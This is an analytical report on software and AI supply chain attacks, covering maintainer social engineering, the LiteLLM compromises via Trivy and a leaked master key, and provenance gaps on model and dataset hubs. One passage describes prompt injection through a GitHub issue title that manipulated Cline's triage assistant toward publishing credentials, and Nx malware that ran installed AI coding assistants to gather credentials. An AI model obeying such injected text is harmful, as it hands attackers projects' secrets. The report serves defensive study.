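*Other Attempts to Take Over Open Source Projects* (Schneier, 2024) reports that OpenJS staff also recognised the pattern at two popular JavaScript projects outside the foundation and informed the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The emails resemble the pressure on Collin, but the senders never got far enough to publish anything, so their intentions are less certain than Jia Tan's.

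The evidence from 2026 is stronger because several people recognised the same trick. After the axios attack, maintainers of other JavaScript packages told Socket they had received similar invitations. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* names the maintainers of Mocha, dotenv and Lodash among the targets. The attackers posed as company representatives, recruiters or podcast hosts, and offered fake updates for video software. They persuaded the Mocha maintainer to download malware, but The Hacker News describes the attempts on these other projects as unsuccessful.

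On 7 April, OpenSSF issued another warning, *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack* (Robinson, 2026). This time, attackers were impersonating a well-known Linux Foundation figure to steal developers' login details.

Google attributed the axios attack to UNC1069, its name for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Larsen, in *UNC1069 and the Axios Supply Chain Attack*, bases this on an updated version of malware that the group had used before and on overlaps in the servers that controlled it. Amazon later attributed the chalk and debug compromises to the same group, along with an earlier compromise of typo-crypto, a little-used npm package (AWS, *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, 2026). News coverage dates these findings to 29 July 2026. On 11 August Amazon corrected the post to clarify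 that the attackers had deceived a maintainer in the chalk, debug and axios cases, and it no longer made that claim about typo-crypto.

Amazon gives its attribution "medium confidence". It cites reused code, similar techniques and the servers that controlled the malware, but the technical indicators it lists all come from typo-crypto, so outsiders cannot use them to check the link to chalk and debug. One similarity it mentions is the use of scripts that run during installation. The axios attack used such a script, but this fits poorly with OSV's account of debug, whose malicious code acted only in browsers. The attribution of axios is better supported because Google and Amazon reached it separately.

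### The cases nobody has found

Amazon found the typo-crypto attack only because it was investigating axios. The attackers had altered the package in March 2025, more than a year earlier, and few people had downloaded it. Amazon believes they were practising for larger attacks. Without the axios investigation, the first known attack in this series would have been the one on chalk and debug.

The discovered cases are probably unrepresentative. Attacks on popular packages tend to be found sooner, and clumsy attacks may also be easier to find. The event-stream attacker used an outdated function that produced a warning, and the XZ backdoor slowed every login. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer, so neither 78 days nor 34 is a good estimate of how long such attacks usually last.

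Failed approaches are even harder to count. The maintainers whom Socket heard from came forward after axios had made the news, and others may have ignored a strange invitation without reporting it. Nobody has counted successful handovers to honest strangers either. Tarr had shared his publishing rights before without trouble, and open-source projects often depend on newcomers taking over from people who leave. These cases would look the same even if the risk of any one handover were very small.

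### Maintainers of AI components

Very few similar approaches to maintainers of AI libraries, models, datasets or agent skills are publicly known. The targets named in 2026 maintain general JavaScript packages, as did those in the 2024 warning. The closest case may be DuckDB, a database that data scientists often use. Attackers compromised its npm packages a day after Junon's, in what Socket considers the same phishing campaign. Attackers also compromised the AI library LiteLLM in March 2026, but Datadog judges that attack unrelated to the one on axios.

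This is weak evidence that maintainers of AI packages are safer. The group Amazon describes is looking for money, and cryptocurrency wallets may have been easier to rob. AI systems can also inherit packages the group has attacked, since an agent or tool server written in JavaScript may well use chalk or axios.

A handover like event-stream's could happen just as easily on a model hub. Model cards usually don't specify a revision, so a new owner could replace the files that later users download. Existing derivatives would keep the old weights.

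A similar attack on a model or dataset would probably be harder to discover. Freund could measure the delay that the XZ backdoor caused, and security companies could recognise suspicious code in the chalk package. Altered training data might cause neither a delay nor a warning. The main file in a model repository contains the weights, which a person cannot read to see what has changed. The XZ attacker relied on the same difficulty by hiding code in test files that few people could usefully inspect. Agent skills are easier to review because they are mostly plain text.

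Generative AI may also reduce the work needed for long deceptions. Jia Tan did real work on XZ for more than two years, and needing that much time limits how many projects one person could attack this way. Amazon warns that attackers can now generate plausible code histories and invented maintainers, but it gives no example of anyone using them to win a maintainer's trust.

### Approval, funding and succession

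One proposed defence is to require a second maintainer to approve every release. This would probably have stopped the axios attack, because the attackers controlled one account and DigitalBrainJS recognised the problem within about 80 minutes of the first release. It could also have protected chalk, where at least one other person could publish. However, the registry would have to enforce the rule, because the attackers could have used Saayman's greater permissions to switch off a rule set by the project.

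The benefit also depends on attackers not deceiving both maintainers. If attackers had a 5% chance of deceiving each one, independently, they would have a 0.25% chance of deceiving both. Independence is doubtful, however, because the attackers in the 2026 campaign approached many maintainers with much the same story.

A second approver would have been less effective against the event-stream and XZ attackers. Tarr had already left event-stream. Another approver could reasonably have accepted flatmap-stream, because its first version was harmless. The version range would then have allowed the malicious version in without a new event-stream release that needed approval. At XZ, the second approver would have been Collin or Jia Tan. Collin appears to have let through one of Jia Tan's harmful changes, which disabled a security feature with a well-hidden typing error. An approver who rebuilt the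 release archive from the public source might have noticed the extra script, but that takes much more work than reading a proposed change.

Funding would address the exhaustion that made XZ vulnerable. Collin said openly that his resources were too limited, and a paid second maintainer might have removed the need for Jia Tan's help. Collin did not set up a donation account until January 2025, ten months after the attack came to light. Funding is less clearly a solution when a maintainer has lost interest, as Tarr had. Tarr suggested paying maintainers but preferred that people who depend on a package help maintain it. That is reasonable to ask of direct users, but people who depend on a package indirectly may not know it exists.

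Neither Junon nor Saayman was trying to give up a package. Funding alone probably would not have protected them, though a maintainer who needs paid work might be more willing to answer a supposed recruiter or company founder. For Junon's case, Eriksen recommends that registries require influential maintainers to use login methods that resist phishing, such as hardware keys. Such login methods would not have been enough for Saayman, because the attackers controlled his computer.

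Rules for handing over packages are most relevant to the event-stream case. A registry could tell dependent projects when a package changes owner and delay the new owner's releases for some weeks, or an organisation could adopt abandoned packages. Either would have given others a chance to ask who right9ctrl was. A waiting period would have made little difference at XZ, where Jia Tan contributed for 14 months before gaining commit access and for another 14 before misusing it. Checking contributors' identities might have helped, but it would also turn away honest volunteers who prefer anonymity.

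Projects also need a plan for when a maintainer suddenly loses access to an account. Junon had to ask for help through npm's public contact form while the malicious versions were still spreading, and DigitalBrainJS knew what was wrong with axios but could not stop it. A rule letting any established maintainer freeze new releases would have helped both. A malicious maintainer could abuse that power to block updates, but a temporary freeze does much less damage than a malicious release.

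## Cases of compromised AI libraries and build pipelines

An attacker can get a maintainer's credentials through a build pipeline tool that can read them, without deceiving the maintainer. In March 2026, attackers used such a tool to compromise LiteLLM, a Python library for calling more than 100 language model services in one common format. In October, an unknown attacker took control of LiteLLM's release pipeline and used it to publish another malicious version.

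LiteLLM is an attractive target because many teams run it as a shared server that stores their access keys for all these services. A break-in at one server exposes every account it uses, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM's credentials

The March attack started with Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, someone exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole a powerful access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones.

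On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Akamai (2026) also traces this attack to the token stolen three weeks earlier. If someone other than TeamPCP ran hackerbot-claw, the access must have passed to TeamPCP between the two attacks, but this is an inference. TeamPCP also altered trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside other projects' GitHub pipelines, by redirecting 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious code. A tag is a movable label, so a pipeline that had used the same version tag for months could suddenly receive different code.

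LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its own pipeline without pinning the version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists two other causes. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to Docker registries, which distribute ready-to-run copies of programs. Trivy could therefore read all of these credentials, although it needed none of them.

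Dholakia and Jaff call this their "present understanding" of the theft. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also gives a token exposed through Trivy as the cause, but PyPI worked with LiteLLM's maintainers on the response, so its report is not fully independent confirmation.

Accounts differ on how the malicious releases then reached PyPI. The threat intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) wrote that LiteLLM's build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly. Direct upload is more likely, because FutureSearch, the AI research tools company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found no matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the accounts describe "different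 stages of the same attack chain". The theft and the upload can be separate stages, but that does not explain CloudSEK's statement that the build published the releases.

The attackers may have had more than a PyPI token. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the repository owner's account closed the public report of the attack as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's accounts. In an early statement, LiteLLM also suspected that a maintainer's PyPI account had been compromised.

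### How long the March releases were available

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained code for stealing credentials. In 1.82.7, the code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, so some users who installed this version were exposed but not compromised. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Reachability analysis could therefore have ruled out compromise for some users of 1.82.7, but not for any users of 1.82.8.

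LiteLLM says the compromised releases were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure for how long the malicious releases were available is the most credible. PyPI estimates that people normally download LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. Forty minutes at that rate would produce only 68,000 downloads, far fewer than PyPI counted for the malicious versions alone. The shorter estimates also imply that the releases were gone before PyPI received its first report, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Even so, CloudSEK, SOCRadar and GitGuardian (2026) all repeat the 40-minute figure. LiteLLM advises users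 to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which is safer than relying on its estimate.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, including 23,142 of version 1.82.8 through pip, Python's standard installer. It treats each of these pip downloads as a separate environment where the malware ran, which is probably an overestimate because some downloads are repeats.

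### Projects that inherited LiteLLM

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that name LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Most set only a minimum version, 283 set no limit, and another 383 set an upper limit that was too high to exclude the malicious versions. These figures cover only direct dependents, so they omit packages that inherit LiteLLM through another package.

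A much smaller share of installations than of packages was exposed to the attack. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned and fetched the latest version. Lockfiles explain much of the difference, but a lockfile protects only the project that uses it. If an agent framework's maintainers lock LiteLLM for their own tests but publish the framework with an open version range, a new user can still receive the malicious release. SOCRadar lists DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the AI tools that could have pulled in LiteLLM this way.

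FutureSearch documented one such case on one of its own computers. An engineer was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with a plugin that connected it to a tool server. The plugin pulled in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 as a transitive dependency. A bug made the malware in that version start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and the engineer used Claude Code to help find the cause. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

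| Step in the March attack | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy's stolen access to a malicious Trivy release | Aqua's account of the incident, reported by SOCRadar and The Hacker News | Documented |
| Malicious Trivy to LiteLLM's publishing credentials | LiteLLM's investigation, and PyPI's report | Inferred, but well supported |
| Stolen credentials to versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | The releases on PyPI, with no matching release on GitHub | Releases documented, direct upload inferred |
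| LiteLLM through a plugin to a developer's computer | FutureSearch's examination of its own machine | Documented |
| LiteLLM to users of the other packages that allowed it | The version ranges those packages declared | Exposure possible, compromise unknown |

### Why the official Docker image escaped

A Docker image bundles a program with the other software it needs. LiteLLM reports that users of its official image were unaffected because the image pins its dependencies and does not rely on the PyPI packages that the attackers replaced. The second reason matters more, because pinning every other package would not have helped if the image had installed the latest LiteLLM from PyPI. Developers who built their own images that way during the attack could have received a malicious version.

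The official image may also have escaped compromise because the attackers chose not to replace it. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same environment as those for PyPI. Attackers who could read the PyPI credentials could probably also have read the Docker ones and used them to replace the image.

### Build tools as unlisted dependencies

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Such a list for LiteLLM in early March would have named the packages its users install, but not Trivy, because the pipeline used Trivy to scan the software and did not include it in the release. A customer could have checked every listed component, found no fault and still received the malicious version a few weeks later.

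A build tool that can read publishing credentials can affect a package's users without reaching their computers. Trivy was in effect a transitive dependency for anyone who installed LiteLLM, but no package record named it. Registry graphs that leave out development tools, as Zimmermann and colleagues' mostly does, have the same gap.

A list of the tools in LiteLLM's pipeline would have included Trivy. The list would also have needed to record the version used in each run, because the pipeline installed whichever version the system's package manager supplied, according to CloudSEK. Before 19 March, even that list would have shown only a respected security scanner. A reviewer would have needed to ask what the scanner could read and why it ran in the same environment as the PyPI credentials.

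A product's bill of materials is more useful once people know which release is malicious. A company could then search its bills of materials for LiteLLM 1.82.8 and find products that inherited it through a framework. The search would miss cases like FutureSearch's, where the plugin was on an engineer's computer and not in a product.

### Stolen credentials as a way to the next project

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware in a popular package steals developers' credentials, which attackers then use to publish more malicious packages. Telnyx, a communications company, was another victim. PyPI attributes the malicious release of Telnyx's Python package to a token exposed through Trivy. The release was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

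Other organisations have confirmed harm from the same campaign. The Hacker News reports that Checkmarx, a software security company, traced unauthorised access to its GitHub repositories to credentials stolen through Trivy, and that attackers published malicious files there. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents at EU institutions, judged with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account and the theft of about 91.7 GB of compressed data. Neither case depended on LiteLLM, but Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it.

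Stolen credentials keep working until they expire or someone revokes them, so removing the malicious package doesn't end the risk. In July 2026, more than three months after the attack, the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use credentials from the campaign long after the theft.

### What the figure of 434,000 counts

The figure of 434,000 pipelines, often given as the size of the March attack, comes from CloudSEK's report of 11 August, which listed them as "potentially exposed". CloudSEK warned that the figure described reconstructed exposure and did not prove that every organisation on the list had been compromised. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, instead states that the attack affected 434,000 "software pipelines".

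CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that the number is a count of captured files and exfiltration events (occasions when malware sent out stolen data), not distinct pipelines. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files, which is probably the same material. The security company Hudson Rock obtained the archive and linked about 27% of the files (118,829) to 2,488 company domains.

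CloudSEK estimates that each file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, but it has not removed duplicates. One pipeline can produce many files because it may run hundreds of times in a few days. CloudSEK's table lists 5,642 runs for the telecoms company Orange. It also lists 2,242 runs for Volkswagen with no exposed secrets, so even a confident match with an organisation may not mean that it lost a credential.

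Most of the material probably did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085, or 95%, appeared in the data before 24 March, when the attackers published the malicious LiteLLM versions. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. CloudSEK also names Trivy and KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx, as sources of its data. GitGuardian nevertheless presents the archive as what the attackers stole during the 40 minutes that the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI.

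The remaining 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March or later, but this is not a count of LiteLLM's victims either. Some of them may have been exposed through Trivy that day, and some of the 2,085 may also have installed LiteLLM. The data came from criminals, and the companies that analysed it sell services for finding this kind of exposure. CloudSEK would not say whether any organisation had disputed being included.

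### The October release

LiteLLM's first explanation of the October attack was partly wrong. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, the company initially believed that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Two days after the attack, Jensen and Wang (2026) replaced this with a fuller account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. Both work for LiteLLM, Jensen as its director of security.

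The attack has been traced to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system that let AI agents propose changes to code. LiteLLM quickly removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and copied the GitHub token used by the platform's agents. The agents needed permission only to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and was unrestricted, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then ran workflows on temporary branches to steal similar tokens from two engineers, and deleted the records of those runs minutes later.

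The attacker waited until 21 October to alter the release pipeline. They tried to make it take LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule and made the change. The malicious repository belonged to "Berri-AI", not the real owner, "BerriAI", according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

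Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and the other's to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

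The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and the Docker images followed six minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

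This time, using the official Docker image did not protect users. The attacker's images carried labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", which many users rely on to get the current version. Anyone who fetched an image by one of those labels during the attack could have received the malicious one without choosing version 1.107.0. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

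Most of this account relies on LiteLLM's own records. Outsiders can check the leaked file and the malicious releases, but not the attacker's entry to the Agent Platform. Jensen and Wang infer that the attacker's motive for using two engineers' tokens was to avoid attracting attention.

### Why the changes made after March did not prevent it

LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline after the March attack. It separated the security scans from the publishing step and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replace a long-lived token with a short-lived one issued to an approved workflow. A malicious scanner could no longer steal a PyPI token and use it days later. LiteLLM later published a post on why these changes did not prevent the October attack. Jensen and Wang's description shows that the main weakness was the owner's account. By controlling it, the attacker could change what the approved workflow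 published without stealing a publishing credential.

After the March attack, FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented it, because the attackers would have needed to compromise LiteLLM's GitHub workflow instead of a PyPI token. The October attacker did compromise the workflow, and the signature didn't help because the genuine pipeline produced it. LiteLLM has since stopped signing its Docker images with a stored key, which an attacker could steal, but the October attacker had the pipeline sign for them.

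LiteLLM's security controls were less independent than it suggested in its first post, where it wrote that the attacker had to overcome "multiple independent security controls". The owner's token could override the approval rule for code changes, and Jensen and Wang acknowledge that it could also have removed the rule requiring the office device. Two engineers' approvals offered little extra protection once one attacker had both tokens. As with axios, a rule enforced by the registry would have been harder to defeat.

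Fully revoking the master key would have stopped this route with much less effort. Aqua made a similar mistake with Trivy when it learned of the theft and replaced its credentials but left the attackers some access. In both cases people had noticed the danger weeks or months before the malicious release. A leaked key still works after it is deleted from a repository, so anyone who has copied it can use it until it is revoked.

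### mistralai, Nx and Cline

In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for using the French company Mistral's models. It was one of more than 170 packages, most of them on npm, in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM can also call Mistral's models, but it sends web requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using the package, so the attack did not affect LiteLLM's dependency chain. Someone who had installed the malicious package alongside LiteLLM for another purpose could still have been compromised.

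If LiteLLM's developers avoid a package, they must maintain the code for those requests themselves. That extra work is easier to justify for a simple connection to a web service than for a large numerical library.

Attackers have reached other AI developers through automated workflows. In August 2025, attackers used the title of a proposed code change to run commands in a workflow belonging to Nx, a popular JavaScript build tool, and stole the project's npm publishing token. They then published malicious Nx releases that collected credentials from developers' computers, in some cases by running AI coding assistants already installed there. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI warned against workflows that use a project's privileges to process text that outsiders control.

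An AI assistant can create the same weakness without running the outsider's text as code. In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline, an AI coding agent, that also installed another agent, OpenClaw. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that instructions in the title of a GitHub issue could manipulate the AI assistant that sorted Cline's issues, and that an attacker could then reach the project's publishing credentials. The timing suggests that the attacker used this route. The assistant would not have appeared in a list of Cline's packages, although it gave strangers a possible way to reach everyone who installed Cline.

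## Surveys of model and dataset hubs

FutureSearch could list the packages that depended on LiteLLM because packages must declare their dependencies, but nobody has to declare where a model came from. To learn how far an unsafe model has spread, researchers search public code for its name and look for other models whose publishers say they built on it. These searches find many links that pose no danger and miss others that might.

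### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They looked for these models in the code of GitHub repositories, packages published from those repositories, the base-model field of other models, and Spaces, which are applications that run on Hugging Face.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Share of the 16,977 | Extent |
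|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 22.1% | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 0.4% | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Base-model fields | 136 | 0.8% | 419 derivatives, 43 of them flagged |
| Spaces | 657 | 3.9% | 1,239 applications |

More than 99% of the flagged models had no derivatives on record, and four models accounted for 206 of the 419 derivatives. YOLO11, which detects objects in images, had the most, with 100.

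About one in ten of the derivatives carried a flag. Across the hub, the rate is nearer one in a hundred, based on the 1.4 million repositories Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. The higher rate among derivatives fits the researchers' view that unsafe files can pass down a family of models, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people who fine-tune a model tend to keep its file format. Either way, inheritance explains few of the flags, since only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent have a flagged parent.

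### One model in all four places

Nguyen and colleagues trace one model, whose name they shorten to lxyuan/distilbert-student, through the whole chain. The model classifies text as positive or negative and had been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because its weights are stored in a pickle file that could run code.

The model's name appears 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories. One belongs to Activepieces, an open-source automation tool whose Hugging Face plugin uses the model. Its developers also publish container images, similar to LiteLLM's Docker image, from the same source code. In all, five repositories ship images that contain the model. On Hugging Face, 82 Spaces also use the model. Some load it directly, so any harmful code in the model file would run on Hugging Face's servers.

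The model has 24 derivatives with 11,925 downloads between them, more than half the downloads of all 419 derivatives in the study. Only four of the 24 had switched to safetensors. The rest kept the older format, and several triggered warnings about the code they import. Most had never been scanned.

A derivative's use of the older pickle format is weak evidence that it inherited anything harmful. When a developer opens the parent's file to fine-tune the model, any code in the file runs. The training program then normally writes a new file from the weights in memory, without the parent's code. A malicious pickle file therefore mainly endangers the developer who does the fine-tuning, rather than people who later download the result. Those people can still be exposed if the derivative includes an unchanged copy of the original file, or if it is an adapter, which requires loading the original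 model too.

The example from Nguyen and colleagues establishes wide exposure to the flagged file but not compromise, because they do not describe what the file does when opened or name anyone it has harmed.

### Which counts are too high and which too low

The researchers call their figures a likely lower bound. That is reasonable for the number of derivatives, but probably far fewer than 5,040 public repositories could run a harmful file.

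To study how developers use the flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues excluded test files and non-Python files, which left 817 repositories. Some of the excluded repositories may load flagged models from other programming languages, but many mentions are harmless. Hugging Face's test model alone accounts for 976 of them, and an exact search for a model's name also matches comments and lists.

In the remaining code, the researchers compared the flaws of 289 models with how programs loaded them. They found 554 places where a program loaded a model in a way relevant to the model's flaw, and 553 of these lacked a safeguard. This is their best evidence that a mention can lead to real danger, although they could not tell from source code whether a program ever ran.

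Even the figure of 553 may be too high. In 261 cases, the developer had left out a safety setting or switched it off, and the study does not separate the two. PyTorch has applied its setting by default since version 2.6, so some programs that leave it out are protected anyway. The study also found no recurring pattern in which a program checked a model's hash or signature before loading it. Its method looks for common patterns, so it could have missed a few developers who make these checks.

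| Weakness in the evidence | Figure affected | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A flag may mark a harmless file | All counts of flagged models | Too high |
| Code may name a model without loading it | 5,040 repositories, 1,239 applications | Too high |
| A package may leave out a model that its repository mentions | 185 packages | Too high |
| A program may assemble the model's name as it runs, and private code is out of view | 5,040 repositories | Too low |
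| A publisher may not name the parent | 419 derivatives | Too low |
| A publisher may name the wrong parent | 419 derivatives | Either way |
| Many derivatives may never have gone through a scan | 43 flagged derivatives | Too low |
| The scanner does not look for poisoned training data | 16,977 flagged models | Too low |

### Missing and wrong parent records

The size of the shortfall in the 419 depends on how often publishers name a parent, and most do not. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that publishers name a base model for 29.6% of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and a training dataset for 7.1%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also puts the share of models with a named parent below 30%. Some of the remaining 70% or so have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, so the share with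 a missing record is smaller.

Surveys disagree about how many models have any documentation. Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% have no model card. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) requested the card of each of 1.86 million models and found that 67% had one. The second figure is more credible because it comes from a full count. The first may loosely restate a finding in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which examined about 800,000 models. At least 36% of those had no card, and about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origins.

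Even informative model cards often name the root of a model family instead of the immediate parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* estimated from a manual check of 500 cards that fewer than 165,000 of the 800,000 models named their actual parent. Suppose an attacker tampers with a chat model made from a popular base model. If a developer fine-tunes the chat model but names only the base model on the card, a search for the chat model's derivatives will miss the developer's model.

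Skipped parents also make model families look shallower than they are. Laufer and colleagues found some chains of nearly 40 generations, but most recorded chains are short. Their counts of fine-tuning links imply that 191,072 models had a recorded parent. Of these, 40,922 (21%) also had a recorded grandparent and 10,965 (6%) a great-grandparent. On this evidence, most recorded derivatives are one step from their base, so a compromised base model would reach most of its known descendants directly.

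Derivative models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card with wording such as "automatically generated". Automation doesn't necessarily make lineage records worse, because training software can fill in the parent's name when a person might forget.

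Software can also restore some missing information afterwards. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which lacked a licence or a record of how they were derived from their parent models. Model repositories usually include a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing details from the names of these settings and the repository's tags.

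Adding the predictions more than quadrupled the number of chains in which every step had a known method, from 31,795 to 131,788. Ajibode and colleagues' summary describes this as an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the share of the final total that the predictions added. Some of the predicted labels will be wrong. They also cover only links that publishers had already recorded, so they do not reveal parents that nobody named.

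Comparing models' weights can reveal false or missing parent records. *Spanner* (2026) used this method to check 101 parent records on Hugging Face and found two that did not match the weights. It also found eight models from one project that listed Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, although by one measure their weights were about 100 times closer to those of a related model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The sample is too small to give an error rate for the hub, but it suggests that missing records are a bigger problem than false ones. An attacker could still name a respected parent to make a model look trustworthy.

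### Account names that others could register

A correct parent record can also become wrong later. A model's name on Hugging Face combines its publisher's account name with a name for the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, reported that when a publisher deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again and publish different models under the old names. A program that requests a model by name alone would then receive the new owner's files.

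If a publisher deletes an account, downloads fail until someone else registers the name, which may give developers some warning. They may get no warning if the publisher first transfers its models to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and programs that still use the old name start to receive the stranger's files.

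Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thousands of GitHub repositories that referred to models under Hugging Face account names that anyone could register. They found more such models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google. In tests, they registered abandoned names and published their own models under them, and Vertex AI and Azure ran the replacements. A customer who chose a model from one of these catalogues could have received a stranger's code without visiting Hugging Face.

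The researchers ran these tests themselves and do not describe a real attack of this kind. Google responded to their report in February 2025 with daily scans that stop customers from deploying models whose publisher's account no longer exists. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying problem remained.

They recommend pinning a model to an exact revision or keeping a verified copy. After a takeover, downloading a pinned revision should fail because the new owner's repository would not contain it. Existing fine-tuned models would keep their own weights, but an adapter that loads its base model by name could get the new owner's files. If a derivative's record of its parent model did not specify a revision, it would then point to a model that the derivative's publisher had never used.

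*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the web addresses of Spaces. Other websites can embed a Space in their pages. If the Space's owner deletes it, someone else may be able to get the same address and show different content there.

A name that disappears and returns has not necessarily been taken over. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) monitored a registry of tool servers for 89 days and found 778 cases of a listing disappearing and returning. Nearly all returned with identical content, which suggests temporary faults. The survey did not record who owned the listings, so it could not rule out a change of owner. Monitoring a model hub in the same way, while also recording owners, could show whether anyone has exploited abandoned names.

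### How datasets are copied and recombined

Developers often build a new training dataset by copying parts of older ones, filtering them or combining several. *OpenDataArena* (2025) treats these relations as a graph and traces each recent dataset back through its ancestors. Information about these relations is scattered across papers, hub pages and blog posts, often with informal dataset names that the researchers' software has to match to entries on the hub. The graph includes only datasets hosted on Hugging Face and released since 2020, so it leaves out older and privately held sources.

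To judge whether a dataset inherited a problem from its source, users often need to know how it was made as well as where it came from. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), which started from 83 datasets of mathematics, code, science and general text, recorded both. Some publishers wrote only that a dataset was "based on" another. If someone later finds poisoned examples in the source, users cannot tell from this description whether the publisher copied them, rewrote them or filtered them out.

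Datasets that look separate may come from the same few sources. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined collections of problems with checkable answers, which developers use to train models to reason, and traced them to five core sources. Three were large collections that had absorbed many earlier datasets. Later datasets had reused much of the other two without clear credit. An attacker who poisoned one of the five before others copied it might reach many datasets, though filtering could remove the altered examples. As with fine-tuned models, later changes to the source, including corrections, would not reach existing copies.

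Licence surveys give a rough idea of how well this copying preserves information, because researchers can check a copy's label against the original author's terms. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) found that 66% of the Hugging Face licences it analysed belonged in a different category of permitted use, and that the errors often made the terms look more permissive. A wrong licence is not a security flaw, but if copying so often loses or changes the licence, it is unlikely to preserve the record of where the data came from any better.

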